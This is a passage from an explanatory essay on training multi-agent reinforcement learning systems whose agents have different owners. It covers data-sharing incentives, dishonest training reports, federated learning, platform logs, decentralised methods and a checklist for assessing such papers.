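It might agree if the training rule guaranteed it more, for example through a larger margin in the obedience constraint. But then the owners would have to bargain over the training objective, much as a sender and receiver can bargain over a reporting rule.

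Ending the access after training doesn't fully protect separate owners, because the trained policy keeps what it learned. If a buyer's agent trains on a seller's real costs, then even after the developer deletes the data, the agent's offers will still reflect roughly how low that seller can go.

### The trainer as a receiver

Even if the owners agree to share, the trainer has to trust what they send. Suppose a professor has recommended 150 of 300 students at random. Of the 100 strong students, 50 were recommended, but the professor's employer tells the trainer that all 100 were. The false report doesn't change the total number of strong students, so a check on totals finds nothing wrong. But the recruiter's agent learns that hiring a recommended student gains 1/3 on average, when it actually loses 1/3.

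The biased adviser's owner faces the same temptation. If it adds 0.1 to every state in the training record, a receiver that learns to match the record will choose actions 0.1 too high.

So the original problem recurs in training, with the owner as the sender, the trainer as the receiver, and the training data as the message. The recruiter's own records of past hires might expose the false data, but independent learning could have used those records too. The extra data are most valuable where the recruiter has no records of its own, such as for students it turned down, but false data are also hardest to detect there.

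An owner can also submit one policy for training and deploy another, unless secure hardware shows that the two are the same.

#### Competitors who train a model together

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analyse this temptation in federated learning, in which several firms keep their data to themselves and send updates to a shared model. In the simplest version, every firm wants to estimate the same average. Each sends the average of its own data to a server, which averages these numbers and returns the result. A firm's reward is

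(average squared error of the other firms) − λ × (its own squared error)

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with harming its rivals.

Suppose one of ten firms shifts the number it sends to the server by 10 in a random direction, which moves the server's average by 1. The other firms don't know this, but the firm responsible can subtract the error and recover the honest result, so the lie harms only its rivals. Dorner and colleagues show that rational firms often manipulate their updates so much that joint training becomes useless.

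Dorner and colleagues' main remedy is side payments, inspired by peer prediction, that penalise firms for manipulation using only what the server can observe. The expected payments cancel out when everyone is honest, so firms still prefer joining to working alone. When the task is to estimate an average, the server can avoid using money by sending a less accurate result to any firm suspected of manipulation. Dorner and colleagues also tested payments on two standard datasets, of handwriting and Twitter posts, and found that payments could make honesty worthwhile there too.

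The method suits firms whose data come from similar sources, because each firm's update is then evidence of what the others should look like. If only one professor has taught a student, the trainer has nothing to compare that professor's record with. The payments must also outweigh whatever the owner gains later from a badly trained opponent, and the trainer may not know how large that gain is.

### What access is plausible in practice

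The table shows what one side's learning process could plausibly get from the other side in five cases.

| Case | Private observations | Actions | Policy | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer simulates both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes, including gradients | Yes, if the developer models them correctly |
| A platform has full logs of a market | Only those that users submit or the platform checks | Yes | Only by inference | Prices and sales, but not what a deal was worth |
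| Rival firms' bargaining agents | No | Offers made to each other | No | No |
| Vehicles from different makers | Only what a vehicle broadcasts | Visible movements | Perhaps outputs, in a shared simulator | No |
| Language-model agents from different laboratories | Only what they put in messages | Messages and visible actions | Outputs, and gradients if the weights are public | No |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*, assume that the trainer has a log of both players' private information, actions and rewards. They say this models auctions, procurement and logistics on platforms that keep central records.

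A platform has records of bids, but it may not know what the item was worth to each bidder. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 each bid half their value in equilibrium. The platform can then recover the values by doubling the bids, but only if the bidders play this way. If they learn that the platform will use the results to train agents that bargain with them, they have a reason to bid differently. A platform has better data if its rules already make honest bidding worthwhile, as in a Vickrey auction, or if it can observe the private information later.

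Liu and colleagues prove that a policy's exploitability, or how much a well-prepared opponent could gain against it, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as much data. The records must also cover every response an opponent could make to the equilibrium strategy, and a log of ordinary trading may not contain the unusual ones.

The law may forbid rival firms from using a common trainer even if they want one. In November 2025, the US Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. According to the government's complaint, the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords. The settlement would stop it from using competitors' confidential data to set rents, and would allow training on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. *Proposed DOJ settlement provides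 guidance on use of competitive information*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the ban on using the data while the software is running applies to data of any age.

Like centralised training, the settlement distinguishes training from use, but it restricts both. It concerns competing sellers, so it doesn't directly determine what a buyer and a seller may share. But a trainer that served many competing sellers would raise the same concern. A firm can more easily train its bargaining agent against simulated rivals with invented costs, but real rivals may behave differently.

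**Vehicles.** *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes centralised training as the dominant approach in current research, but warns that it may be infeasible where privacy and limited observability are critical. Vehicles can observe each other's positions and movements without anyone's permission. A manufacturer would probably be more willing to submit its driving policy to a shared simulator, in a form others can run but not inspect, than to publish it. Other manufacturers could then see how the policy responds in traffic, but not how it weighs a passenger's hurry against another driver's delay.

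**Language models.** If the provider's terms allow it, a laboratory can often pay to use a competitor's model, give it an invented limit price and train its own agent against it. The competitor's model will behave much more like the partner the agent will later negotiate with than a simulated rival would. But the laboratory won't know what instructions a real customer will give that model, and the provider may update it at any time.

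### What centralisation buys

The evidence is mixed on whether sharing improves agents enough for their owners to put up with the difficulties. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms on 20 tasks in which agents both cooperate and compete. Each agent's reward included a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. They divided the tasks into four groups and compared the best centralised method in each group with the best independent one.

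| What the tasks are about | Which did better | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Centralised | 4.8% | 2.8% to 6.7% |
| Trust | Independent | 7.7% | 2.8% to 13.1% |
| Collective action, with a temptation to free-ride | Independent | 11.8% | 6.6% to 19.4% |
| Reciprocity | Unclear, with centralised ahead | 2.9% | −1.5% to 6.8% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between tasks and runs. Pant and Yu suggest that a centralised critic has more trouble when the agents' own actions keep changing the relationship, for example by building trust.

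The ranking also depended on the rewards. In a task based on Apple's App Store, independent learning did 8.1% better when each agent received only its own payoff. Centralised training did 1.7% better when rewards included a share of the partners' payoffs, and 3.5% better when all the agents had the same reward. The better method changed between the first two reward settings in 11 of the 20 tasks, and in 9 of those it changed from independent learning to centralised training.

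This matters for agents with different owners, who would normally train each agent on its own payoff. This evidence suggests that centralised methods often do worse under those conditions. However, the agents in Pant and Yu's tasks choose only how much to cooperate and send no messages, so the results don't show whether centralised training helps a receiver interpret a biased sender.

The argument for central access is stronger when an agent has to learn how the game itself works. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains a model to predict what will happen in a two-player game, so that the agents can practise inside it. The paper argues that such a model needs both players' actions, because otherwise it can't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits.

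They demonstrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any result involving paper counts double. Suppose a model is given only its own player's moves. If the opponent plays rock half of the time and scissors a quarter of the time, paper earns 2 × (1/2 − 1/4), or 0.5, on average. If the opponent swaps those frequencies, paper earns −0.5, although the rules haven't changed. In the experiment, a model given both players' moves learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of the model given only one player's moves grew during training.

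Holeček and Lisý call centralised training a "mathematical necessity" here. The claim is convincing if the model of the game must stay correct against any opponent, but an agent that only has to do well against its current opponent needs less. In many games, including the letter game, the players see each other's moves anyway.

Holeček and Lisý's system needed about a quarter as many real games as one standard method to reach that method's final playing strength in a hidden-information version of noughts and crosses. It did worse than that method in a small poker game until they adjusted its settings. These tests compare learning with and without a model of the game, so they don't measure the value of central access by itself. They also cover only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where a sender would have no reason to tell the receiver anything useful.

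### Working with less information

*MARLEM* (2026), a simulator for local energy markets, describes fully decentralised training as the best match for the constraints of many real systems. The drawback of such training is that every agent faces partners who keep changing. Several methods are designed to reduce this problem without full central access, but each still needs some information from outside the agent.

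**Inferring the other agent's policy.** *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) points out that competing agents may be unable to exchange information. The paper's agent starts with a list of possible models of the other agent and updates its belief in each one as it watches the other's actions. In a simulated company, agents choose whether to work for themselves, the group or both, and they misperceive each other's choice one time in five. The method learned the best policy faster than the alternatives, even when none of the models on the list was correct.

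This method doesn't need the other agent's private observations, unlike the method for inferring policies in MADDPG. But He and colleagues assume that everyone receives the same public signal about the company's health, so no agent has inside knowledge to report. A recruiter who sees only letters can't infer whether the professor recommends weak students until some of the recommended students have started work.

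**Exchanging critics over a network.** *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) removes the central trainer from MADDPG. Each agent keeps its own observations and rewards, predicts what the others would do in its place, and in some versions shares its critic's parameters with its neighbours. In a cooperative task, the original MADDPG scored higher with two or three agents. With four or five agents, the final scores were about the same, but the original learned more slowly.

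Each critic still requires every agent's true actions. Since a critic estimates its owner's future reward, sharing its parameters may also reveal what the owner wants. In tasks with opponents, Bolliger and colleagues don't use the opponents' rewards, so each agent assumes that its opponents want to minimise its reward. A recruiter who assumed this about the professor would ignore every letter, and the two would babble.

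In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), the agents tell each other their rewards but keep their observations and policies private. They reveal much less than if they shared all three, but their reports must still be honest, because an agent that exaggerates its losses could get the others to do more for it.

**Training with varied partners.** In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents aren't told what kind of partner they face and have to work it out during the game. They play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of their training games are against another learning agent, and half are against simple programs. Each program has its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible result of the previous round.

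Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told each agent who its partner was, the agents learned to defect. Both conditions matter because an agent that has to identify its partner learns to adapt during a game, which makes it exploitable. Its partner can behave so that the agent's best response is to cooperate, while cooperating less itself. When two agents try to exploit each other like this, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

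Each agent needs only its own observations, its own rewards and its partner's visible moves, but the developer has to supply enough different partners. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, neither agent has private information that the other needs. A developer could apply the idea to recommendation letters by training a recruiter with professors of varying honesty, but the recruiter could only tell the professors apart by seeing how its past hires turned out.

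**Using a mediator.** Ivanov and colleagues train a mediator that acts for any agent that agrees to let it. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner gets −5. If both agents sign up, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one signs up, the mediator defects for that agent. An agent that signs up therefore gets 2 if the other also signs up, and never gets less than it would by defecting on its own.

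The mediator sees the observations of the agents that sign up and learns from their rewards. Agents can always stay out, so Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator to make signing up worthwhile. But this doesn't give the agents a reason to report their observations truthfully. If the mediator made the hiring decision using the professor's report, the professor would call every student strong.

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic technique that lets several data owners calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. This could make owners more willing to take part. But the calculation works equally well on false data, so owners still need audits, payments or some other reason to be honest. The finished policy can also reveal private information. For example, a professor who sends the recruiter's agent enough test letters can find out how many weak students it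 tolerates.

### A test for papers that assume centralised training

A reader can ask the following questions about any such paper. The answers here are for the letter experiment by Lin and colleagues.

1. **Who controls the agents in training, and who will own them later?** One research team controls both. The professor and the recruiter in the story have different employers.
2. **What does each learning process get that the agent wouldn't normally have?** The professor's gets the recruiter's policy and an estimate of its rewards. The recruiter's gets nothing extra.
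3. **Where would that information come from outside the simulation, and could its owner gain by changing it?** It would come from the recruiter's employer, who could gain by making the recruiter look harder to persuade. The professor would then have to be more honest to get anyone hired.
4. **Did the researchers test the agents with partners from other training runs?** They report results for professors and recruiters that learned together.
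5. **Does the method beat independent learning when each agent receives only its own payoff?** The professor does better, but only with the obedience constraint.
6. **What stops an owner from changing the agent after training?** Nothing does, so the professor's employer could retrain it.
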